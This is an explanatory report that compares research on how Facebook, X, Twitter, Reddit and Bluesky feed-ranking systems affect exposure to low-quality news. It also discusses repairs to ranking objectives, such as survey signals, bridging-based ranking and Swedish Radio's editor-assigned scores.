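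Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook's measure counted a source as untrustworthy if it had two or more reports against it. If Facebook's ranking used the same reports to demote sources, the ranked feed would naturally do well on this measure.

A companion experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, this reduced content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, but it also reduced political news by more than half and left participants knowing less about the news.

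Meta could not veto the findings, and the academics had the final say over what they wrote. But the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes this criticism along with Wagner's view that the studies were rigorous.

### The emergency measures

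Facebook was changing its ranked feed while the experiment ran. Bagchi and colleagues point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes, meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible as false claims of voter fraud spread after the election. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. *Science*, which had published the experiment, printed the objection as a letter in September 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures*.

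To estimate the effect, Bagchi and colleagues used a different Meta dataset, which counts views of links to more than a thousand news sources. They rated the sources with Media Bias/Fact Check and got similar results with NewsGuard. From election day, 3 November, until early March 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of views was about 24% lower. They conclude that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of the difference between Facebook's two feeds.

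A rough calculation suggests that the measures probably do not explain the whole difference between the feeds. The untrustworthy share was 41% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and the emergency period covered a little over half of the experiment. If the measures reduced the ranked feed's untrustworthy share by 24% during that period, the share would still have been about 32% lower than the chronological feed's without them. To account for the whole difference, the measures would have had to reduce the share by nearly three quarters during the emergency period. But this calculation combines two datasets that define "untrustworthy" differently, and Bagchi and colleagues warn that a surge of election misinformation could have hidden part of the measures' effect.

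Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That caveat is a fair answer to anyone who applies their findings to all algorithms, but readers could not learn from it that the system had changed partway through. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, which continued the argument over disclosure with two of the project's researchers, points out that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

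The experiment shows that Facebook's ranked feed in late 2020 contained a smaller share of untrustworthy content than a chronological feed did. It gives little reason to credit engagement signals for the difference, since a company can rank posts by predicted reactions and still demote particular sources. According to Bagchi and colleagues, some Facebook employees have claimed that the company later dropped the emergency measures for the sake of growth.

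The 2.6% average also hides large differences between people. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), which used data on all active American adults on both platforms, found that the average user saw little from sources that repeatedly published misinformation and that exposure was highly concentrated among a few users. In an experiment in the same paper, cutting feed exposure to these sources by about 70% had no measurable effect on numerous outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance. Reducing low-quality news in a feed may therefore change people's views less than critics of these feeds hope, at least over a few months.

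### Less news on X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran the next large experiment without X's participation (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They recruited American users through a survey company in the summer of 2023 and paid them to use either the ranked "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people in the final sample, about 85% said they had mostly or always used the assigned feed.

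Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts of their chronological and ranked feeds. At the start, 784 participants ran it, and 599 did at the end. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11.3% in the ranked ones. After adjusting for differences between users and between the two rounds, the researchers estimated that the share of posts from news organisations was 58.1% lower in the ranked feeds. Liberal and conservative outlets each lost more than half of their share.

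Political posts rose from 46.5% to 50.2% of the feed even as news declined, and posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Someone who follows a local newspaper might therefore see less of its reporting on the council and more posts from people who are angry about the council.

The experiment does not establish why X showed fewer posts from news organisations. One reason may be that the ranked feed adds posts from strangers, which leaves less room for the outlets people follow. Posts in that feed also averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one, so news outlets may have appeared less often because their posts get fewer reactions. The type of feed had no significant effect on how many news outlets participants followed, so the difference does not seem to come from people losing interest in following the news.

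These figures measure the amount of news but not its quality. Gauthier and colleagues counted posts by news organisations without rating them, so a careful newspaper and a careless one counted equally. Because they also classified posts by author, an activist's link to the council investigation counted as activism.

### Fewer links on Twitter, and sometimes worse ones

Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, did rate the sources. Before the 2022 US midterm elections, they created 20 automated Twitter accounts, each of which first followed a Senate candidate. The accounts then followed more people, either ones Twitter recommended or ones whose posts their existing contacts had shared. From 2 to 25 November, the researchers logged in to each account twice a day and saved about 50 posts from each feed. They analysed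 only 18 accounts because Twitter's restrictions had left gaps in the data for the other two.

A link counted as low quality if it led to a site on the Iffy Index of Unreliable Sources, a list drawn from Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the chronological feed and the second is for the ranked feed. The percentages are averages across accounts.

| Leaning of the accounts followed | Links shown | Low-quality share of links | Low-quality links as a share of all posts |
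|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,412 → 157 | 3.8% → 9.0% | 0.7% → 0.1% |
| Neutral | 4,708 → 1,237 | 11.0% → 20.0% | 2.5% → 1.3% |
| Right | 2,394 → 270 | 31.5% → 29.3% | 5.8% → 0.7% |

Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning accounts all saw fewer low-quality links in the ranked feed, because they saw far fewer links of any kind. But for left-leaning and neutral accounts, a larger share of the remaining links was low-quality. Among neutral accounts, ranking cut the number of low-quality links by about half, from 496 to 250, and the number of other links by more than three quarters. For right-leaning accounts, the low-quality share fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant.

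The result for left-leaning accounts is less certain than the one for neutral accounts, because the left-leaning accounts saw only 14 low-quality links in their ranked feeds in more than three weeks. The accounts also never liked, shared or replied to anything, so Twitter had to guess their interests from the people they followed. The feed might have developed differently for someone who regularly opened stories on one topic.

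On some measures, whom accounts followed made a bigger difference than ranking. In the chronological feeds, which no ranking algorithm had ordered, low-quality links made up about eight times as large a share of all posts for right-leaning accounts as for left-leaning ones.

### A ranking for credibility on Reddit

Comparing two existing feeds cannot show what would happen under a ranking that no platform uses. Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, tried to predict this for the main politics forum on Reddit, a site where users post links and discuss them. Until 2017 Reddit published a copy of its code, including the formula that ordered each forum's posts:

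score = sign(u) × log₁₀(max(|u|, 1)) − a / 45,000

Here u is upvotes minus downvotes, and a is the post's age in seconds. A post loses one point every 12.5 hours, so it needs ten times as many net votes to keep the same score. A council investigation posted 12.5 hours ago with 1,000 net votes would tie with a new post that has 100.

Researchers who know the formula can separate the effect of a post's position from the effect of its appeal. When two neighbouring posts have almost equal scores, which one ranks higher is close to chance. Moehring compared such pairs and estimated that moving from second place to first increases a post's comments by 43.6%.

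Moehring then built a model in which a reader first notices a post, which is more likely near the top, and then decides whether to comment. Readers differ in how much they like to comment on posts from credible or partisan publishers. Moehring estimated these preferences from readers' past comments and used them to predict what readers would do if the order of the posts changed. A publisher counted as highly credible if it scored above 0.65 on the composite rating by Hause Lin and colleagues.

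Reddit's formula showed everyone in the forum the same ranking. In the model, a personalised ranking that maximised comments would widen the differences between readers. People who usually commented on credible publishers would continue to do so, while those who preferred less credible ones would see and comment on even more of them. This would concentrate exposure further, a pattern also found in the Facebook data.

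Moehring also modelled rankings that gave extra weight to credible publishers. The most extreme version, which maximised comments on articles from those publishers, reduced total comments by 5.0%. A milder version reduced comments by 2.0% and raised the average user's share of comments on credible publishers by 6.8 percentage points. In a later version of the paper, *Personalization, Engagement, and Content Quality on Social Media*, Moehring (2024) again concludes that a small loss of engagement could bring a substantial improvement.

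If these estimates are right, a platform that ranks purely by engagement gets a few per cent more engagement and a worse mix of sources. But no reader used the credibility ranking. The model also holds the supply of articles fixed, so it leaves out new sites that might try to earn a good rating. The forum was unusually orderly, since posts generally had to link to a news article and repeat its headline exactly. Ranking by credibility could lose more engagement in a feed where investigative reporting competes with insults and holiday photographs.

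### What people react to when nothing ranks the feed

If users themselves prefer low-quality news, removing engagement ranking would solve only part of the problem. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) looked for this preference on X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. They collected almost 11 million posts with links to rated news sites, most of them from January 2024, and scored the sites' quality with Lin's composite.

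Mosleh and colleagues compared each user's posts with other posts by the same user, so that differences in audience size wouldn't distort the results. A newspaper's official account may have millions of followers and a conspiracy theorist only a few hundred. Links to the lowest-quality sites got about 7% more likes and shares than links to the highest-quality ones. Lower-quality links got more engagement on all seven platforms, including those where most users lean left.

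People posted many more links to high-quality sites, and those sites received far more engagement in total, even though individual posts linking to lower-quality sites had a 7% advantage. This advantage came more from low engagement with well-known outlets such as The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal than from the success of hoax sites. Paywalls did not explain the low engagement. Some readers may have seen the story elsewhere or learned enough from the headline.

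Mastodon is the most useful platform for separating the role of users from that of algorithms because it shows posts in chronological order. Low-quality links still had a particularly strong advantage there, so the pattern can arise without an engagement-ranking algorithm. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that users' own taste for novel, negative or moralising content may be enough to produce it.

Ranking can still do harm, because a system trained to predict reactions will learn whatever preferences people have and can then show the preferred posts to people who would not otherwise have seen them. On Mastodon, by contrast, a popular post spreads only as far as users share it.

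Only X, of the seven platforms, made view counts available, and these give a rough idea of how much its ranking system contributed. A user's low-quality links also got more views there, but the relationship between quality and views was only a fifth as strong as the one between quality and engagement. X apparently did not turn most of the extra reactions into extra reach. Its ranking may have held those posts back, or the people who shared them may have had few followers, and the data can't show which. Because views and reactions each increase the other, the data also don't directly show how much of the effect came from the algorithm.

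The study is also observational. A user might add angrier comments to links from worse sites, and followers might be responding to those comments rather than the links. Users who always share sources of similar quality contribute little to the estimate. The study leaves out Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the researchers could not get comparable data.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Platform and period | Comparison | Measure of quality | Result |
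|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, late 2020 | Usual feed and chronological feed | Sources with repeated reports, as recorded by Meta | Smaller untrustworthy share in the usual feed |
| Duskin and colleagues | Twitter, November 2022 | Ranked and chronological feeds of 18 automated accounts | Iffy Index | Far fewer links; low-quality share higher for left-leaning and neutral accounts |
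| Gauthier and colleagues | X, summer 2023 | Ranked feed and chronological feed | None; counts posts by news outlets | 58% fewer posts by news outlets in the ranked feed |
| Moehring | Reddit's politics forum, before 2018 | Actual ranking and modelled alternatives | Lin's composite, above or below 0.65 | Personalised engagement ranking widens differences between readers |
| Mosleh and colleagues | Seven platforms, mostly January 2024 | Links posted by the same user | Lin's composite | About 7% more engagement for the lowest-quality links |

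### Why the results differ

The experiments on Facebook and X, and the Twitter audit, compared each company's whole ranking system with a chronological feed. Those systems include penalties and filters as well as predicted reactions. The ranked Twitter feeds in the audit had 83% fewer links than the chronological ones, which could mean that Twitter demoted links deliberately or that posts with links attract few replies and likes. If links are deliberately demoted, a company could bring the news back by dropping one rule, but if they attract few reactions, it would have to change what the ranking rewards.

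Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by building the ranking themselves. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky, which lets outsiders supply their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 US election, 2,000 users each saw one of three feeds, including one ranked by engagement and one in chronological order. The engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The experiment is better evidence of the effects of engagement signals, but the researchers measured the tone and subject of posts rather than the quality of news sources.

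A chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline. It favours accounts that post often, so a site that publishes fifty stories a day gets fifty chances to appear at the top, while a four-month newspaper investigation gets one. This may have helped untrustworthy sources on Facebook, though the published figures do not measure this effect.

Switching to a chronological feed also doesn't undo the algorithm's earlier effects. Gauthier and colleagues found that people who switched to X's ranked feed started following more conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feeds too. Friends also share what their own ranked feeds show them, as Iyer notes of the Facebook experiment. Both effects make the two feeds more alike, so the experiments may underestimate how much ranking has changed the news people see. The experiments also don't measure changes in what publishers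 write, because those changes reach both groups equally.

Studies disagree partly because platforms change their ranking systems over time. According to Duskin and colleagues, a 2024 study of Twitter by Wang and others found less news in the ranked feed but slightly more trustworthy sources. An earlier audit by Jack Bandy and Nicholas Diakopoulos found that both major news brands and junk news sites gained a larger share of exposure. Twitter changed its ranking between these two studies, and Facebook changed its own during another study. Companies rarely announce such changes.

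The studies also divide by different totals. Guess and colleagues reported untrustworthy content as a share of everything in the feed. By that measure, Twitter's ranking helped all three groups in the audit, because it removed so many links. Duskin and colleagues also calculated low-quality links as a share of all links, and found that this share rose for two of the groups. The share of the whole feed is more useful for judging how often people encounter bad sources, and the share of links is more useful for judging how well the ranking chooses among news stories.

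Source ratings apply only to posts that come from, or link to, a rated source, so they can miss false claims in other posts. Duskin and colleagues therefore also checked posts against 135 election rumours, such as the claim that marking a ballot with a Sharpie pen would invalidate it. Right-leaning accounts encountered at least one of these rumours in 14% of sessions with the chronological feed and 28% with the ranked one. Over the same period, the proportion of their sessions with a low-quality link fell from 93% to 27%. Anyone who counted only links would conclude that ranking had protected these accounts and would miss the increase in rumours.

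## Do better signals repair the objective?

Some of the ranking changes that make those studies hard to compare were attempts to repair the objective. Since 2012, platforms have added watch time, comments, survey answers and ratings of publishers to their ranking scores. A company may call such a change a success because people stay longer, complain less or feel more warmly towards political opponents, even if the council investigation ranks no higher in the feed.

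### Reading and watch time

A click doesn't show whether an item was worth opening. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan who wants Wimbledon highlights but keeps landing on videos of people in their bedrooms talking about the match. When the company added watch time to its ranking in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%.

In 2014, Facebook began to use reading time against clickbait by checking whether people who opened a link stayed to read or came straight back. Headlines that withheld information got a lot of clicks, but people in a survey preferred informative headlines 80% of the time (Facebook, *News Feed FYI*, 2014). Facebook then added the time people spent looking at a post in the feed, because they often wanted to see serious news that they didn't want to like or comment on (*Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories*, 2015). It later added a prediction of how long a user would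 spend on an article after clicking (*More Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing*, 2016).

These changes should help the investigation compete with the umbrella story, which takes a few seconds to read. But Digiday warned that ranking by reading time could hurt publishers that deliver news efficiently, and MarTech's *Facebook starts counting time spent when ranking links in people's feeds* suggested that publishers might pad articles or make pages load slowly. According to Social Media Today, Facebook had prepared for some of this by excluding loading time and applying a threshold so that long articles would not get an unfair advantage. On YouTube, some creators shortened their videos so that more viewers would finish them, while others made them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told them that neither was a reliable way to rank higher.

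In August 2016 Facebook admitted that many pages still relied on clickbait, and it added a system that recognised typical clickbait phrases. Facebook said its staff had first sorted tens of thousands of headlines by whether they withheld essential information or exaggerated. A headline such as "What the driver did next" would count as withholding information, however long people spent on the story.

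Watch time can also be high for videos that disappoint viewers. PPC Land quotes a YouTube director, Todd Beaupré, on viewers who keep watching for a payoff that never comes, and Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was looking for a measure of "quality watch time". Reading and watch time measure attention better than clicks do, but they don't measure accuracy.

### Facebook's points for conversation

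In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" over passive reading and watching. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of The Wall Street Journal described the internal points system in 2021. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a share without text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. Exchanges between people who were close earned extra points.

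With the probabilities from the X example, such a system scores the provocative post 1.27, the umbrella headline 0.60 and the investigation 0.45, assuming every reply is a substantial comment and every repost is a share without text.

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) recount in *Choosing the Right Weights* that BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, warned Facebook that the change was helping divisive content go viral and so encouraging people to produce it. They also quote a leaked Facebook document in which European political parties complained that the change had forced them to be more negative. The Wall Street Journal reported that one Polish party's team said its share of negative posts had risen from half to 80%. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, recalls in Hendrix's *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (2024) that many publishers said the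 company's incentives led them to publish things they were not proud of.

Publishers and parties had reasons to blame Facebook for their own choices, and they could not know what they would have posted under the old ranking. Still, they described the same incentive despite their different interests, and that incentive is also visible in the points.

Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. That may be true, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint that the points changed what publishers and parties wrote.

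Facebook's own tests found little effect on readers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites internal documents showing that 0.5% more people reported the highest level of satisfaction under the new ranking. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being after six months. Like other comparisons between groups of users, these tests could not detect changes in what publishers wrote.

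Facebook later removed some of these incentives. Its researchers found that the points for angry reactions were spreading misinformation and other low-quality content. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook had cut the angry reaction's weight to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation, and their activity did not fall. In 2021 Facebook stopped promoting political posts for their predicted comments and shares. Accuracy is at least one part of news quality, so the drop in misinformation is better evidence of repair than the satisfaction figures. But readers can also be reasonably angry when an investigation shows that a councillor rigged contracts, and that story loses the points from their angry reactions too.

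### Asking the public which outlets to trust

Later in January 2018, Facebook announced that it would also favour news sources that its users trusted. It surveyed people on whether they recognised a website and how much they trusted it. Mark Zuckerberg explained that each website's score was the share of people familiar with it who trusted it.

For a 2019 paper in *PNAS*, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 1,980 Americans how much they trusted 60 websites: mainstream outlets, highly partisan sites and sites that published false stories. Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but people across the political spectrum trusted them far more than the other two kinds. When Pennycook and Rand gave the two parties equal weight, the public's trust ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

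They also found that leaving out people who did not know a site, as Facebook did, made the ratings much less accurate. People tend to distrust sites they have never heard of, and with hoax sites they are usually right. The few who do know a hoax site are more likely to be its readers. But a good local newspaper is just as unfamiliar to most of the country. Counting everyone would lower both sites' scores, while counting only those who know each site could give both a high score.

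Users might also try to manipulate the ratings. Ziv Epstein, Pennycook and Rand tested this in 2020 by telling half of their 984 participants that their answers would influence social media rankings. Those participants gave more partisan answers, but the ratings still agreed closely with fact-checkers' judgments. This was a survey experiment, so it cannot show what would happen if a political campaign organised its supporters to rate outlets.

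Public trust ratings track news quality more closely than reading time or comments do. But they apply to whole outlets, so they cannot identify an outlet's best stories.

### Surveys as training data

Platforms also rank items by predicted survey answers, as Meta does with its "worth your time" question. Five of the seven platforms represented at the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper used such predictions, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute found the practice "far from pervasive". The two findings differ perhaps because the workshop attracted companies already interested in the practice.

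Platforms usually survey a small random sample of users, so occasional users have the same chance to answer as people who comment all day, and publishers can't easily influence the results. But predictions of users' answers can be poor. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the actual answers. The wording of the survey questions also matters, since people can like a post without thinking it is good for the world.

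Using survey answers in ranking has sometimes reduced low-quality news. When Facebook included predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey question in its ranking of political posts for 15 days in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. But ranking by stated preference can filter out posts from political opponents, as it did in the simulated feeds of Milli, Carroll and colleagues.

YouTube asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts watch time as "valued" only if the rating is four or five. It does not rely on these ratings for news because, it says, someone may be very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat. Instead, it trains a model on the judgments of human evaluators, who consider things such as the speaker's expertise and reputation. It also demotes "borderline" videos, which include misinformation that does not quite break its rules. This led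 to a 70% drop in the time people in the United States spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. That figure depends on YouTube's own classification, but it concerns the quality of information rather than viewer satisfaction.

In the recent Meta study *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the video they had just seen. The answers helped predict whether people came back the next day, raising a model's accuracy from 78% to 83%. Answers to "Was this video worth your time?" did not help.

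They then added a model of the new answers to the video ranking for a 14-day experiment. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reported content fell by 1.36%, and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. The last two figures measure complaints, though Bakhshi and colleagues describe the changes as better content quality. They also say that two weeks cannot establish long-term value to users. The survey is a better proxy for return visits, so it is a good repair for a platform whose target is retention, but the umbrella website's regular readers would probably also say that they planned to come back.

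### Two stronger repairs that did not last

In 2020, Facebook had asked users a more ambitious question: whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". According to the internal analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the posts with the widest reach were worse than average on both counts. In November of that year, Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel of The New York Times reported that Facebook had trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and had demoted those posts. This reduced objectionable posts in the feed, but people opened Facebook less often. The company then tried a weaker demotion, which left more objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce visits, and adopted it.

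The question also measures news quality imperfectly. A reader who calls a report of rigged contracts "bad for the world" may be judging the rigging rather than the report. Former employees have said that Facebook chose the wording because the answers matched other measures of misinformation, so the question looks like an indirect way of demoting content the company already considered bad.

The same journalists reported that Facebook also had secret quality scores for news publishers. Days after the November 2020 election, it gave those scores more weight. The change made outlets such as CNN, NPR and The New York Times more visible and partisan pages on the right and left less visible. Some employees wanted to keep this "nicer" feed, but Facebook called the change temporary and ended it in December.

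This repair used news quality more directly than any of Facebook's others. Its effect is hard to isolate because Facebook had many other emergency measures in force after the election.

### Approval across political divides

Another approach, bridging-based ranking, favours items that appeal to people who usually disagree, rather than items that appeal to the most people. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments attracting a politically mixed audience tended to be of higher quality than those attracting only one side.

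X uses the best-known version for its crowd-written Community Notes. Its published model explains each rating of a note as a sum:

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The system estimates all of these terms from past ratings. If only people on one side rate a note highly, the model attributes those ratings to the note's slant. X shows a note publicly if its helpfulness term is high enough, which usually requires approval from people with different viewpoints.

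Applying this to news could help or hurt the investigation. Suppose 80% of raters oppose the councillor's party and 20% support it. The table uses made-up approval rates and assumes the two camps are equally far from neutral, so helpfulness is roughly the midpoint between their approval rates.

| Item | Approval among opponents | Approval among supporters | Simple average | Midpoint of the two camps |
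|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council investigation | 90% | 30% | 78% | 60% |
| Provocative post | 50% | 20% | 44% | 35% |
| Umbrella headline | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The investigation scores higher on a simple average, but the story about a lost umbrella scores higher once both camps count equally, because nobody has a political reason to dislike it. Cross-divide approval is good at detecting one-sided appeal, but it can also penalise accurate reporting that one side does not want to hear, and it does not measure whether a story is trivial.

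### Field experiments during the 2024 election

Researchers can now test such rankings without a platform's permission by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that rearranges a feed before it appears. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this with 1,256 X users for ten days in the summer of 2024 (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, *Science*, 2025).

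The 2024 preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* describes an experiment on X. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. After three days with unchanged feeds, some participants saw far fewer flagged posts and others saw more. Seeing fewer made participants' feelings towards the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. The preprint reported no significant change in likes, reposts or time on X.

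The experiment is good evidence that reranking can change feelings, at least for a week, but it did not measure news quality. This system might demote an accurate article that quoted a politician's threats, but it would not demote a false article that was polite. It might also fail to demote a post calling everyone on the council a thief, since the post insults all parties equally.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a larger and longer study, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people over six months around the election. They chose three of the five through a competition among researchers.

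| Ranking | What it did | Effect on hostility between parties |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | No significant change |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults and moral outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | No significant change |
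| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | No significant change |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 credible and politically varied news sources | −0.044 standard deviations |

Diverse Approval avoids the umbrella problem because its replacement posts had to be about political or social issues. All five estimates pointed towards less hostility. The combined estimate was a reduction of 0.027 standard deviations, or a 1.5-degree smaller gap between people's feelings about the two parties. The estimates are too close together to establish which ranking worked best.

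Averaged over all five rankings, people spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms should not assume their current feeds maximise engagement. However, participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes.

Add News is the most relevant of the five here because it chose outlets using experts' ratings and filled up to 15% of the feed with news. Over six months, it did not significantly increase people's knowledge of the news, the outcome it was meant to improve. Some participants may have scrolled past the extra stories or already known about them, and the extension did not work on phones, where most people use social media.

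### Choosing the weights

Each new signal also needs a weight. Milli, Pierson and Garg propose three criteria for setting it:

- faithfulness to value, or how much likelier people are to take the action on an item they value more on reflection;
- resistance to strategy, or how costly it is for a producer to inflate the signal;
- noise, or how much the predictions of the action vary because the model has limited data.

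They model two producers competing for one reader's attention. For the reader, the best weight on each signal is proportional to its faithfulness divided by its noise:

weight ∝ faithfulness / variance of the prediction

Faithfulness here is the probability of the action for the better item minus the probability for the worse one. The table shows this difference for the probabilities in the X example, with the investigation as the better item.

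| Action | Investigation minus provocative post | Investigation minus umbrella headline |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | −0.03 | +0.005 |
| Repost | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Like | +0.03 | −0.10 |

No action is faithful in both comparisons. Negative weights, such as −10 for a reply and −1 for a like, could put the investigation first, but a post with no reactions would then rank above all three. The threshold on predicted replies that Li and Gao propose does not solve this either. The ranking needs a signal that is positive in both columns.

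A survey question such as "Did this tell you something important?" might be a more faithful signal. Suppose 60% of readers would say yes about the investigation and 30% about the umbrella story, a difference of 0.30, but there are so few answers that the variance is also 0.30. Reading for over a minute has a difference of only 0.15 but a variance of 0.05. Dividing the difference by the variance gives the survey a weight of 1 and reading time a weight of 3. If the platform collected four times as many answers and the variance fell to a quarter, the survey's weight would rise to 4. A faithful signal may therefore get little weight until the platform has collected enough answers.

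The umbrella website can make its story take a minute to read by adding slides, but faking random survey answers is much harder. In the model, this difference doesn't change the reader's best weights, because both producers put the same effort into inflating a given signal and their efforts cancel out. The effort only wastes their money. This result depends on both producers facing the same costs and on the effort doing nothing for the reader. If the website pads its story and the newspaper does not, reading time starts to favour the wrong item.

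Milli, Pierson and Garg also reranked links that were popular on Facebook in 2017, using the six reactions available. They treated the "love" reaction as a sign of true value and measured the other reactions' faithfulness by how closely they tracked it. Their weights put less misinformation and higher-quality domains at the top than Facebook's weights did, as measured by Facebook's fact checks and Lin's composite rating.

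That is a real measure of news quality, and the weights were not fitted to it. But this was a simulation, so no reader or publisher reacted to the new ranking. The choice of "love" would also disadvantage the council investigation, since few people would respond with "love" to news that a councillor has rigged a contract.

### Do quality signals bring people back?

Platforms would be more willing to adopt quality signals that also increased long-term use. Participants in the 2024 workshop generally believed that many quality signals do, and the best evidence comes from two experiments.

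In one experiment, Facebook removed several quality signals from the feeds of a random group of users. The signals against clickbait and ad-filled websites mattered most. After a month, these users were more active on most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. In another experiment, YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.

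A made-up example shows how a short test can give the wrong answer. Suppose demoting clickbait immediately reduces a platform's visits by 0.5%, but also has a benefit that slowly builds to a 1% increase in visits, getting halfway there in a month. Visits would be down 0.22% after two weeks, back to normal after a month, and eventually up 0.5%. A company that decided after two weeks would reject the change.

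Such reversals seem unusual. At a workshop that informed *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. They also agreed that published cases exaggerate how often this happens, because reversals are more interesting. At Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data matched those based on two months in 95% of experiments. But the experts named changes to content quality as one of three exceptions.

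This casts doubt on Facebook's decision to weaken its "bad for the world" demotion. The loss of visits might have been permanent, or it might have reversed, as the loss from demoting tabloid videos did. Iyer says in the interview with Hendrix that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse figures now for a benefit that may take two years to appear. Some quality signals may never make up for the engagement they lose. In Moehring's model of Reddit, the forum lost some comments when it favoured credible publishers, and the model includes nothing that would bring them back.

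The two experiments support a narrower claim than the workshop participants' general belief. Clickbait, ad-filled pages and tabloid videos disappoint the people who open them, so removing them can eventually help a platform as well as its users. The council investigation differs from an ordinary, honest news story mainly in the months of work behind it and in how it may benefit the town. A reader who gets the ordinary story instead has no reason to feel cheated and may return to the platform just as often.

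## Who can specify what a news ranking should optimise?

Maximising return visits does little to favour the council investigation over an ordinary, honest story, so someone would have to specify that preference. Editors, users, platforms and lawmakers could each do so, but they have different tools. They can state a target, such as original reporting on local government, or restrict a proxy, for instance by banning the use of a person's clicks. They can also require a platform to disclose how its ranking works, but disclosure alone leaves the objective unchanged.

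### Editors

Sveriges Radio, Sweden's public radio broadcaster, ranks its news by scores its journalists assign. Zachrison (2020), who helped develop the system, explains it in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society*. Reporters file each story as a clip of one or two minutes, and an editor rates it before publication.

| Rating | What the editor decides |
|---|---|
| Magnitude | Whether the story is extraordinary, large, standard or light |
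| Public service values | How far it covers neglected places, includes the people affected, comes from the scene, conveys emotion, uses sound well or grew out of contact with listeners |
| Life span | Whether it will stay relevant for a short, standard or long time |

Software turns the ratings into points and orders the stories by them. A story's points start to fall as soon as it is published. In Zachrison's example, a significant story starts with 25 points, enough to lead the website on a normal day, but within a couple of hours a new story of average importance can overtake it.

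Suppose the council investigation starts at 25 points and loses two an hour. A new story worth 16 points would overtake it after four and a half hours. If a "long" rating halved the rate of loss, the investigation would stay ahead for nine hours. Editors can also correct a rating later, Zachrison said in Hamburg Media School's interview *Fünf Fragen an Olle Zachrison*.

This system has an explicit target, and the people who apply it know what the reporter did. They can reward four months of research in procurement records before anyone has clicked on the story. Zachrison says the ratings also prompt useful arguments in the newsroom, for instance about why an investigation that took months is rated only "standard".

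Listeners seem to prefer clips that rate highly on both news value and public service values. An analysis of 32,600 clips found 30% to 40% more listening for these clips, according to The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* (2024). But high ratings also move clips up the playlist, which could account for some of the extra listening.

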